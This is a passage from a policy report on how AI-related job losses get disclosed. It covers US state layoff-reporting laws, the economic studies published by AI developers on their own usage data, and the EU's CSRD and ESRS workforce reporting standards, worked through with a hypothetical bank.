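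The enacted text of SB 951 sets no starting date, although Giella says the law takes effect in July 2027. California laws without a starting date normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, provided that at least 90 days have passed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September, just over 90 days before 1 January 2027, so employers should plan for that date.

### New York's S8706-B

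New York's bill would produce regular figures even when nobody files a layoff notice. It passed the Senate by 38 votes to 22 and the Assembly by 105 to 35, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The final version applies to private companies with more than 50 employees, down from more than 100 in an earlier version.

The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require a company to send the state, by 1 March each year, its estimates of displaced workers, new hires and unfilled positions for the previous calendar year. The estimates of displaced workers and new hires would include people whose hours AI had reduced or increased. The company would also have to describe what it uses AI for, how often, and with what human oversight.

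The estimate of displaced workers combines people who lose their jobs with people who lose some of their hours. A company that lays off 100 people and cuts one hour a week from the schedules of 400 others could report 500 displaced workers, the same number as a company that lays off 500. The state's form could list the two groups separately, and the bill lets the labour department add requirements, but the bill itself doesn't require separate figures.

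The bill also doesn't limit the estimates to jobs in New York. Read literally, it would require a report from a retailer with 40 employees in the state and 4,000 elsewhere, because the retailer employs more than 50 people and does business in New York. The report might have to cover its whole workforce. The department must analyse the results by location, which it couldn't do reliably if some companies reported national figures and others reported only local ones.

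George Borrello, a Republican senator who voted against the bill, asked how anyone would know that AI had made a difference. He gave the example of a business that uses ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone. The bill's wording largely excludes that case, because a position that nobody has ever held isn't "previously filled". His general point still applies, because a business that had once employed an advertising manager would have to judge why it never replaced her. Borrello suggested that the labour department run a survey instead. This would avoid fines, but companies could ignore it.

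A company that fails to report "pursuant to the requirements of this section" would face a penalty of up to $500 a day. Leaving out one of the three estimates would arguably count as a failure to report. An implausible estimate would be harder to punish, because the bill sets no method for estimating and a company that writes zero has still supplied an estimate. The bill has no penalty specifically for inaccurate figures, and it doesn't require companies to keep supporting records or provide for an outside check. As with WARN notices, punishing a false figure under other laws would require proof that the company knew it was false.

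Even a company that files nothing has 90 days to comply after the state notifies it. If it does so to the commissioner's satisfaction, the commissioner must waive or reduce the penalty. The easiest way to comply would be to file three low numbers that nobody can disprove.

The public would probably not see those numbers either. The bill requires the state to publish combined figures by industry, location and company size, but not individual reports. Confidentiality might encourage companies to be candid, as it does in surveys, but it would also prevent investors and journalists from comparing a company's estimate with what its chief executive said about AI on an earnings call. The labour department would have to do that.

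Governor Hochul had not acted on the bill when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* appeared on 4 September, and Giella's December overview doesn't list it among the state laws in force. The bill would take effect as soon as she signed it. If she signed it in December, the first reports would be due on 1 March 2027 and would cover a year in which companies had no instructions about what to record.

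New York's legislature has also considered addressing AI in the layoff-notice law itself. A separate State Senate bill includes a finding that the existing law doesn't identify whether job losses are linked to automation or AI. Another proposal, the "automation displacement protection act", resembles the early versions of SB 951. It would require employers to name the supplier of the AI system and give affected workers a 90-day transition with continued work, pay or retraining, according to the National Law Review. Wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day, twenty times the maximum under S8706-B.

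### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, signed by Governor Ned Lamont in June 2026, uses WARN notices to establish whether job cuts are "connected to AI deployment or other technological changes", in Giella's words. A broad reading of "connected" could include layoffs made to pay for AI investment, which California's wording probably leaves out. Employers making the same kind of layoffs might therefore report AI's involvement in Connecticut but not in California.

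The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act could replace this patchwork with one national set of figures. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Companies and federal agencies would disclose AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would compile a public report. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, says the data would also cover changes in hiring and retraining.

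Neither chamber's version had become law by early December. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

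## What AI developers publish about jobs

The laws and bills on AI layoffs apply to employers, so an AI developer would have to report cuts to its own staff but not what its customers do with its models. Yet developers can see how people at many companies use the same product, which no single employer can.

Usage data don't show what happens to people's jobs. If requests to draft insurance letters double, insurers may have laid off the staff who wrote them, stopped replacing those who left, or kept everyone and sent out twice as many letters.

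A developer also sells the product it is assessing. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary to attract users and investors. But Anthropic sells to employers who don't want a reputation for replacing staff, and legislators might regulate it more heavily if jobs disappeared. So a developer, like an employer, can gain from reporting either a large effect on jobs or a small one.

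### How conversations become statistics

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic makes several choices when it turns private conversations into published statements about work, and outsiders can repeat only some of the steps.

| Step | What Anthropic decides | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling conversations | Which products and dates to include | No, because the logs are private |
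| Labelling them | The categories, and the questions that Claude answers about each conversation | Only on other conversations |
| Separating automation from assistance | Which patterns of use count as automation | Partly, by regrouping the published categories |
| Adding up | How much detail to release | Yes, at the level of detail released |
| Writing the summary | Which results to lead with, and when to publish | They can compare it with the released data |

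The dates of a sample can affect its results. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February, when it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched from one-week samples to continuous sampling. It found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A one-week sample from mid-April would have made tax preparation look far more important than a sample from May would.

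The choice of which products to count has a larger effect on how much work appears automated. People can use Claude in a chat window, through an agent for office work called Cowork, or through Claude Code, which is mainly for programming. Businesses can also build Claude into their own software through an API. The index's API data covers only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so it misses customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service.

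People delegate more in some products than in others, even for the same task. In the June data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation and 12% as collaboration, according to Fortune (2025). If 40% of chat conversations were automated, adding an equal amount of API traffic to the index would raise the automation figure to 59%.

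Claude labels the transcripts itself. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic asked Claude questions about each anonymised transcript, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it had succeeded. A model may fail to detect its own mistakes, and a user who discovers one later may never return to the conversation to say so.

Small labelling errors can distort the results for uncommon tasks. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 conversations concern insurance claims, and Claude labels all 10 correctly. If it also mislabels 1% of the other 990 as insurance claims, it adds about 10 false cases, so about half of the conversations with that label are about something else. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish its customers' conversations, but this means nobody outside the company can measure the error in the actual sample.

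Anthropic then matches tasks to occupations using the US Labor Department's O\*NET database, which lists the tasks that make up each job. It acknowledges that it can't be sure what jobs its users have. If a shopkeeper asks Claude to check a lease, Anthropic therefore counts the request as legal work, whether or not she would otherwise have paid a lawyer.

### Why automation is not the same as job loss

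Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input. This includes a plain instruction, such as "translate this document", and an exchange in which the user only asks for changes, such as a more casual tone. Anthropic counts more collaborative use as augmentation, meaning Claude assists the person.

The distinction between automating and augmenting classifies conversations with Claude, not jobs. A translator who pastes in a document and then spends an hour correcting the result outside Claude counts as automating. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes an Anthropic customer that decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases with Claude's help. An executive who works through each query with Claude would count as augmenting, although the company no longer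 hires the analysts.

A reassuring interpretation in the June edition depends on these choices. When conversations concerned the tasks of higher-paid occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as it did for the lowest-paid, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic suggests that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, AI looks more like a complement to labour than a replacement. But the calculation covers only chat and Cowork, and Anthropic found that AI acted more autonomously in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output.

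For the June edition, Anthropic also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 people's answers to samples of their conversations. Those whose use of Claude was most automated were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. One in ten respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs was above 60%.

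The survey can't show how workers in general are faring. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so someone who had lost a job and stopped using Claude would be missing. Anthropic discloses these limits and says that enthusiasm for AI could explain why respondents who delegated heavily to it were more optimistic.

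### From usage to employment

To study employment, developers have to combine their usage data with figures from other sources. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduced a measure called observed exposure, which combines the tasks a language model could do in theory with those people already use Claude for, giving extra weight to automated use. They could then compare workers in more and less exposed occupations.

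According to the trade publication TechInformed, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since ChatGPT's release, and tentative evidence of slower hiring among those aged 22 to 25. Three days after publishing the study, Anthropic corrected a chart in which the labels for the most exposed and unexposed groups were swapped. Outside economists had commented on earlier versions of the study. By the autumn, one of them, Nathan Wilmers, had become the lead author of two Anthropic studies.

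In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, updated the comparison and again found no relative increase in unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

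The two positions can both be right, because McCrory described what had happened so far and what he expected over the next year, while Amodei was describing the period until 2030. McCrory's public disagreement with the company's most dramatic message is still some evidence that Anthropic lets its economists publish results that don't support the chief executive.

Unemployment by occupation is also a poor way to detect a hiring freeze. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked is not counted in any occupation's unemployment rate. This matters because the payroll evidence suggests that young workers have lost out mainly through reduced hiring.

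Outsiders can use Anthropic's published scores to run their own comparisons. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, matched these scores to wage and employment figures for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment.

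The causal claim is uncertain. The estimated fall was 24.3% for service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect, even though Claude's users are heavily concentrated in computing. Pay at the bottom of the US labour market had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of the decline may reflect the end of that boom. Other economists can test this explanation using the same scores and public wage data, but they can't check whether Anthropic scored each occupation correctly.

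### What Anthropic reports about its staff and customers

Anthropic has more direct evidence about its own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that juniors made up a smaller share of its technical hires as its use of AI agents expanded. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9%, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%.

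Anthropic may employ more juniors than before, even though their share of its technical staff fell. The company roughly tripled in size over the past year, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Suppose its technical staff grew from 100 to 300 while the junior share fell from 21% to 14%. The number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 to 42. If the share had stayed at 21%, there would be 63.

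The difference of 21 juniors would be AI's effect only if nothing else had changed. A company that has become much better known can probably attract more experienced applicants, and might hire them with or without AI. In an internal survey in April, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. That supports the company's explanation, but the managers were also estimating what they would have done without AI.

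*Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), a post on the news blog Bot Mutiny, summarises a Guardian article in which researchers questioned Anthropic's motives for the study. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study was written from the perspective of a company that wanted to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had assessed it. The Guardian reported when Anthropic published the study in October that the company could list on the stock market as soon as November. The Bot Mutiny post also shows how easily a developer's numbers change in retelling, since it describes the fall in the junior share as a drop in "headcount".

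The study draws on personnel records, calendars, staff surveys, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews, far more evidence than most employers have published about AI and jobs. An outsider can check the arithmetic of the published shares, but would need the personnel records to see who counts as junior and how many juniors the company employs.

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position, according to Neely. Most of the companies that reduced hiring expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. One had cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90%.

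The finding that there were few layoffs applies to staff in the United States. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that contractors, especially offshore ones, were affected first. A count of domestic employee layoffs would miss these effects, such as the 60 jobs one bank cut at its contractor.

Anthropic chose the companies for their variety and doesn't present them as representative. Most firms in the confidential survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment. Both results could be accurate, because Anthropic interviewed only its own customers, which probably use AI more than most firms. The interviews were anonymous, so outsiders can't compare the answers with the companies' payrolls.

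### How OpenAI and Microsoft study work

OpenAI followed similar steps in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sampled messages from May 2024 to June 2025 and had AI models sort them by topic and purpose, without a person reading them. They tested the labels against human judgements of a public set of conversations. By the end of the period, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

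That figure leaves out the ChatGPT plans that companies buy for their staff, which people presumably use mostly for work. OpenAI also classifies messages differently from Anthropic, separating requests for information from requests to produce something, which it calls "doing". An hour spent drafting a report with ChatGPT counts as "doing" under OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic might classify the same session as augmentation. Readers therefore can't tell whose product replaces more work by comparing one company's share of "doing" with the other's share of automation.

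OpenAI's study *GDPval* (2025) tests AI on work tasks instead of analyzing conversation logs. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared AI and human answers without knowing which was which. OpenAI chose the occupations, mostly office jobs, and the professionals had to write tasks that a model could complete from the files supplied.

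OpenAI reported that a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did best in the first round. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's in just under half of the comparisons. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it announced a figure of about 71% for that model. The company released 220 of the tasks, so others can run new models on them. But a model that writes a good legal brief has not necessarily replaced a lawyer, who also has to find out what the client wants and take responsibility for the result.

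Microsoft's main usage study, by Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), is also called *Working with AI*. It covers 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024, and leaves out the version Microsoft sells to offices. The researchers recorded the user's goal separately from what the AI did. For example, a user who asks how to fix a printer is repairing equipment while Copilot is teaching, which are activities that belong to different occupations.

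Microsoft then scored each occupation by how often people used Copilot for its activities, how often Copilot succeeded and how much of each activity it could do. Interpreters and translators scored highest. A high score means a chatbot is useful for the activities in a job, and the researchers warned against reading it as a forecast of job losses. Outsiders can use the occupation scores in their own research, as they can with Anthropic's, but can't inspect the underlying conversations.

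### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In late 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, a co-author of the ChatGPT usage study. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm."

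Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened its research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had argued internally that the company should act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. That could be a reason to work on solutions as well as document problems, but it could also become a reason to hold back a study until the company has something positive to announce with it.

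Hiring a chief economist doesn't answer the complaint, because OpenAI already had one in October 2024, almost a year before Cunningham left. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that month and moved the team's economic researchers under the chief economist. Cunningham then joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

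The accounts of OpenAI's internal decisions come largely from unnamed sources, and the company disputes their implication. Outsiders can't check the allegation from OpenAI's publications, because it concerns work the company chose not to publish, and they have no list of the studies it started. The same problem applies to Anthropic and Microsoft, although nobody has made a comparable public complaint about their economists. Anthropic also funds external research, but that doesn't show which internal results, if any, it has withheld.

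### What developers disclose after releasing a model

Even developers that want to be open disclose relatively little about how their models affect people after release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Use and impact after release were among the subjects the companies disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power.

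The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The score fell partly because the researchers raised the standard for several indicators and included four companies for the first time. Two of the new companies, xAI and Midjourney, came last, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores 13 companies on whether they disclose information, not on whether the information is correct. A developer could therefore earn a point for a usage statistic based on a poor classifier. Seven of the companies, including OpenAI and Google, prepared transparency reports for the researchers, who wrote the reports for the other six. Anthropic was among those six, although it publishes more about the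 use of its models at work than most of its competitors.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more encouraging about usage data. The non-profit reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations and rated the leaders' progress in sharing usage information as "significant". It rated the rest inconsistently, as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. It found that the public has more information than ever about AI use and possible effects on jobs, but that developers had published no research on labour sourcing or the abuse of workers.

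Developers publish this research by choice, because the main laws on advanced AI concern safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. A gradual loss of jobs, however large, doesn't meet that definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe harm.

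The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories with the most advanced models to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must look for other large-scale risks too, but the code doesn't require employment figures. Developers also give much of their safety information to regulators in private. Partnership on AI warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, which does little to inform the public.

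One set of voluntary commitments does mention jobs. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers agreed to share anonymised, aggregate findings about how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and skills. They can keep that promise by publishing statistics like those in the Economic Index, without learning whether their customers employ fewer people. A developer that broke the promise by no longer publishing such statistics would probably not be breaking any law.

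## The EU's sustainability reporting rules and what they show about AI and jobs

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) normally requires large employers in the European Union to publish how many people they employ and what share of their permanent staff left during the year, even if they have announced no layoffs. Employers don't have to explain what part AI played unless they judge its effect on their staff important enough to report.

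To see how the rules work, suppose the bank from the earlier example is an EU company with a turnover of €5 billion and 20,000 employees, including the 1,000 in its call centres. As before, it lays off 120 call-centre staff in a year, does not replace 150 who leave, and hires 30 people to support its new AI system.

### Which companies have to report

The CSRD covers the bank because it has more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. The original directive would eventually have covered many companies with only 250 employees. Directive (EU) 2026/470, often called Omnibus I, introduced the higher thresholds and took effect in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026). Non-EU companies can also fall under the rules if their EU turnover exceeds €450 million.

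Some companies that published reports for 2024 are below the new thresholds, and Omnibus I exempts them for 2025 and 2026. They may therefore never publish a second report, in which case readers won't see how their workforces changed after 2024.

A threshold based on employees works poorly for a law that might reveal job losses, because job cuts can exempt a company from reporting. For example, a company that used AI to go from 1,100 employees to 900 could drop out of the rules. A threshold based on revenue alone would keep it covered.

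Omnibus I also cancelled the planned standards for individual sectors, one of which might have given all banks the same way of counting call-centre staff. It dropped the planned move from limited to reasonable assurance, so outside checks on companies' reports will stay at the lighter level.

### How a company decides what to report

The bank has to follow the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). EFRAG, a non-profit association that advises the European Commission, drafts them, and the Commission turns them into law. In December 2025, EFRAG delivered a simplified draft with 61% fewer mandatory datapoints, the facts and figures that a report must contain. The Commission made further changes and adopted the result on 3 July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772*, 2026).

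The simplified standards are now law. Neither the Parliament nor the Council objected by the 4 September deadline, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026), and Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* (2026) dates their official publication to 21 September. According to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*, the standards came into force on 10 November and apply to financial years beginning in 2027 or later, although companies may use them a year early. Most readers will therefore first see the new reports in 2028.

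The CSRD requires the bank to assess double materiality. A topic is material if the company has an important effect on people or the environment in that area, or if the topic creates an important financial risk or opportunity for the company.

Suppose each call-centre employee costs the bank €50,000 a year. Employing 240 fewer people saves it €12 million a year, or 0.24% of its turnover, which investors might barely notice. But 120 people lost their jobs, so the cuts could still be material because of their effect on people. If the test covered only the bank's finances, the bank could probably leave the cuts out of its report.

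The bank makes this judgement itself. Under EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general standard for all topics, it can decide from its strategy, sector and locations whether a topic is material. It has to examine particular effects only if the answer isn't evident. It doesn't have to search exhaustively, and it can often reason in words instead of numbers. Even if it finds that its workforce is a material topic, it can decide that only some parts of that topic are material, such as training but not job security.

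The bank then has to judge whether each piece of information is material, meaning that leaving it out could reasonably influence the decisions of investors or other readers, such as trade unions. The bank must leave out information that isn't material, unless it clearly marks that information as supplementary.

Under EFRAG's draft, companies were "not required" to publish immaterial facts. The Commission changed this to "shall not". The new wording may lead to shorter reports that read less like checklists, according to *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS (3 July 2026) vs EFRAG* (2026), a comparison by IBR-IRE, Belgium's institute of auditors.

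It also makes silence harder to interpret. A bank that leaves out its layoffs can now say that the rules forbade it to include them. Every company therefore has the kind of innocent excuse that, in Dye's model, lets companies stay silent without investors assuming the worst.

The bank's discretion has limits. Its report as a whole must give a complete, neutral and accurate picture. The bank must also consider every year whether anything significant has changed since its last assessment. An AI system that takes over customers' calls would seem to count as a significant change. The assurance provider can ask how the bank reached its conclusions.

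The bank may also omit a material fact if publishing it could seriously harm its commercial position. A breakdown of which calls the AI system handles best might qualify, but the number of people who left probably wouldn't. According to IBR-IRE, a company must disclose each time it uses this exemption and reconsider every year whether it still applies. Readers then know that a figure is missing, which they might not if the bank had left it out as immaterial.

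The bank publishes the result in a separate section of its management report. Companies may later have to tag their figures so that computers can read them. Researchers could then collect headcounts from all the reports automatically. XBRL reports that EFRAG plans to deliver the final list of tags by the end of 2026.

### What the workforce standard requires

The standard on a company's own staff is EFRAG's *ESRS S1* (2026). These are the parts that bear most on job losses:

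| Subject | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| Headcount | All employees by gender, and by country for its ten largest countries with at least 50 employees |
| Contract types | Permanent, temporary and non-guaranteed-hours employees |
| Turnover | The rate at which permanent employees left |
| Non-employees | The total number of self-employed and agency workers, if they are connected to something material |
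| Training | Average hours per employee |
| Narrative | Policies, actions and targets, and how it consults staff and remedies harm |

The final text does not mention AI or automation. It mentions mass dismissals once, in an example about closing a factory during the shift to a low-carbon economy. A company in that position might describe how it moved staff to other jobs or offered early retirement.

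The workforce standard doesn't address AI, but the general standard requires a company to write its own disclosure about any material topic that the standards don't cover in enough detail. If the bank decided that AI's effect on jobs was material, it would have to report on that effect.

But the bank would also choose the measure. It would have to use reasonable and verifiable assumptions and consider how comparable its figures are with those of other companies in its sector. There is no common formula, so two banks could both follow the standard and still publish figures that aren't meaningfully comparable.

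The simplification also removed some of the narrative disclosure requirements. The 2023 workforce standard specifically required companies to disclose whether their effects on staff came from their strategy or business model, according to EFRAG's *Comparative Table of Texts* (2025). That requirement would have fit the bank's case well, since automating calls was a strategic decision. The duty remains under the general standards, which still cover strategy and financial effects, but the workforce standard no longer states it explicitly.

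The bank has to publish even its headcount only if its workforce is a material topic, and the test for individual facts applies after that. A bank with 20,000 employees would struggle to argue that its workforce isn't material. The conditions are more likely to let a company omit its number of non-employees, because it can more plausibly claim that a few hundred agency workers aren't important to its business.

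### What the figures would reveal about the bank

The workforce figures would show the bank's job losses without attributing them to AI. Suppose that all the bank's staff are permanent, and that 1,850 people leave its other departments every year and it replaces them all. In the previous year, it also replaced the 150 people who left its call centres. Readers could then work out the following:

| | Previous year | This year |
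|---|---|---|
| Employees at year end (published) | 20,000 | 19,760 |
| Turnover (published) | 10.00% | 10.66% |
| People who left (calculated) | 2,000 | 2,120 |
| People hired (calculated) | 2,000 | 1,880 |

The number of people who left is the turnover rate multiplied by the average headcount, which was 19,880 this year. The number hired is the number who left minus the fall in headcount:

2,120 − 240 = 1,880

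Readers would see that the bank shrank by 240 because 120 more people left and it hired 120 fewer. This is an advantage over layoff notices, which miss reduced hiring. The bank also doesn't have to estimate a counterfactual headcount.

Readers would not learn whether the extra 120 resigned or were dismissed, because the turnover formula combines resignations, dismissals, retirements and deaths. They also would not learn which department shrank. If the bank had hired 240 more people in its branches, its total headcount would not have changed, and a slightly higher turnover rate would be the only sign of the cuts.

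The standard doesn't require a breakdown by occupation or age either. The 2023 version did require companies to report how many employees were under 30, from 30 to 50, and over 50. Given the US evidence on young workers, a shrinking under-30 group would have been one of the more useful warning signs in a European report.

The 60 jobs that the bank ended at its contractor would be missing too. A separate standard covers workers at suppliers. For three years, a company that can't get all the information it needs about these workers may instead describe its efforts to get it. If the 60 workers had been agency workers in the bank's own call centres, they would belong in its count of non-employees.

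The bank can also affect the figures through its choice of method, which it has to disclose. It can report its headcount at the end of the year or as an average over the year. If it laid off 120 people at the start of December, the year-end figure would fall by 120, but an average of the monthly figures would fall by only 10. It can count employees of each contract type by headcount or by full-time equivalent, and only the full-time equivalent figure would show a cut in hours.

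### What the first reports contained

The first CSRD reports, published in 2025, covered 2024 and followed the original standards. *Assessing Disclosure Quality of Workforce Transformation Under ESRS S1* (Finckh, Brück and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports of ten large European carmakers and suppliers. The industry is a good test because electric cars take less labour to build than petrol ones, so employers had both job cuts and retraining to report.

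The researchers gave each report up to three points for its policies on job cuts, and the same for its actions, targets and figures. They then did this again for retraining. The averages were:

| | Job cuts | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 0 | 0.3 |
| Actions | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Targets | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Figures | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Total out of 12 | 2.3 (19%) | 4.2 (35%) |

Seven of the ten companies scored higher on retraining than on job cuts, and only the French supplier Forvia scored lower. Forvia gave the number of jobs affected by its restructuring plan and how long the plan would last. BMW and Renault scored zero on job cuts.

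The study can't establish that this is selective disclosure, though it looks like it. It covered only the companies' reports, not how many jobs each company had cut, so a company that had cut none would also score badly. Most of the gap comes from targets, and a company has more reason to set a public target for training than for dismissals. Four of the ten companies gave figures for job cuts, compared with three for retraining.

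The study is better evidence that reports are hard to compare. All ten companies treated their workforce as material and disclosed their headcount, but six gave no figures on job cuts, so readers could not tell from these reports which carmaker was cutting the most jobs.

Longer workforce sections weren't more informative about job cuts. The sections averaged about 19 pages. Volkswagen had the longest, at 30 pages, and scored one point out of 12 on job cuts, while Michelin had the shortest, at 10 pages, and scored two.

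*Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Risk Dimension in Corporate Sustainability Reporting* (2026) examined 2024 reports from 20 large companies in telecommunications, finance, pharmaceuticals and retail, across five EU countries. Only two companies identified AI as a source of risk, while 13 discussed cybersecurity and nine discussed data protection. The companies mostly presented AI as a strategic opportunity or a way to run their operations better.

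The study did not count how many companies discussed AI's effect on their own staff. Its checklist drew on the standards for general disclosures and for consumers, not the workforce standard, so it focused on matters such as oversight, privacy and discrimination. The companies may also have had little to report for 2024, as the confidential survey by Yotzov and colleagues suggests. Still, the low count suggests that companies won't volunteer much about AI when the standards don't mention it.

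The EU's earlier, looser Non-Financial Reporting Directive let companies choose their own reporting framework and gave them wide discretion over what was material. *Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Risk Dimension in Corporate Sustainability Reporting* reviews previous research, which found that companies published more under that directive but that the quality of the information did not improve much.

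The CSRD's detailed standards were meant to solve this problem. The carmakers' reports suggest they did so only partly. Companies published their headcount, which the standard defines, but their disclosures about job cuts still varied widely.

### The argument over the cuts

The main argument for simplification is cost. According to the European Commission, EFRAG estimated that its draft would save companies an average of 34% of their reporting costs from 2027 to 2031, or about €3.7 billion. This implies that the original standards would have cost companies roughly €11 billion over those five years. Including suppliers and customers, the total savings would be €4.7 billion. The final version cuts mandatory datapoints by more than 60% and all datapoints, including voluntary ones, by more than 70%, according to EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU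 businesses* (2026).

Employers can also argue that much of the expense produced little of value. EU lawmakers wanted to reduce the risk that assurance providers would push companies to report unnecessary information or spend too much on materiality assessments. Smaller firms also complained that large customers sent them long questionnaires to gather information for the customers' own reports. Companies with fewer than 1,000 employees can now refuse requests for information beyond what a simpler voluntary standard covers.

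The argument is strongest for information that a company has to collect from hundreds of suppliers, and much weaker for its own employees' ages, contract types and departure dates, which its payroll department normally already has.

FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, warned that the deletions and added flexibility could hide companies' effects on human rights, particularly those of vulnerable groups. It recommended restoring key disclosures on labour, gender and governance, and strengthening the double materiality assessment. The Commission had to consult FRA before adopting the standards, but its own changes mostly gave companies more flexibility. For example, companies now have to count discrimination incidents only if they are both substantiated and verified.

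Unions, investors and campaigners have different reasons to object. Unions lose most at companies with 250 to 1,000 employees, which no longer have to publish anything under the CSRD. Investors who want to compare how two banks are using AI need figures that both calculated the same way, but the new standards give companies more choice. IBR-IRE expects some information to become less comparable or arrive later, including information about workers at suppliers. Losing detail about these workers would be among the most harmful changes for campaigners who want to know what happened to outsourced call-centre staff.

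These losses are hard to weigh against the savings. EFRAG expressed companies' savings in euros but described the benefits to readers mainly in words, because they are difficult to quantify. It concluded that its draft would not significantly affect those benefits. That conclusion doesn't cover the Commission's later changes, including the rule against publishing immaterial information and the wider exemption for commercial secrets.

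## Mandatory reports that limited selective disclosure

The EU's sustainability rules let each company judge which facts about its workforce are important enough to publish. Several laws in the United States and Britain give companies much less discretion. They require every covered organisation to publish fixed measures, which are figures with a set formula, scope and date. For example, a factory that has to report how much lead it released last year can't publish its recycling rate instead.

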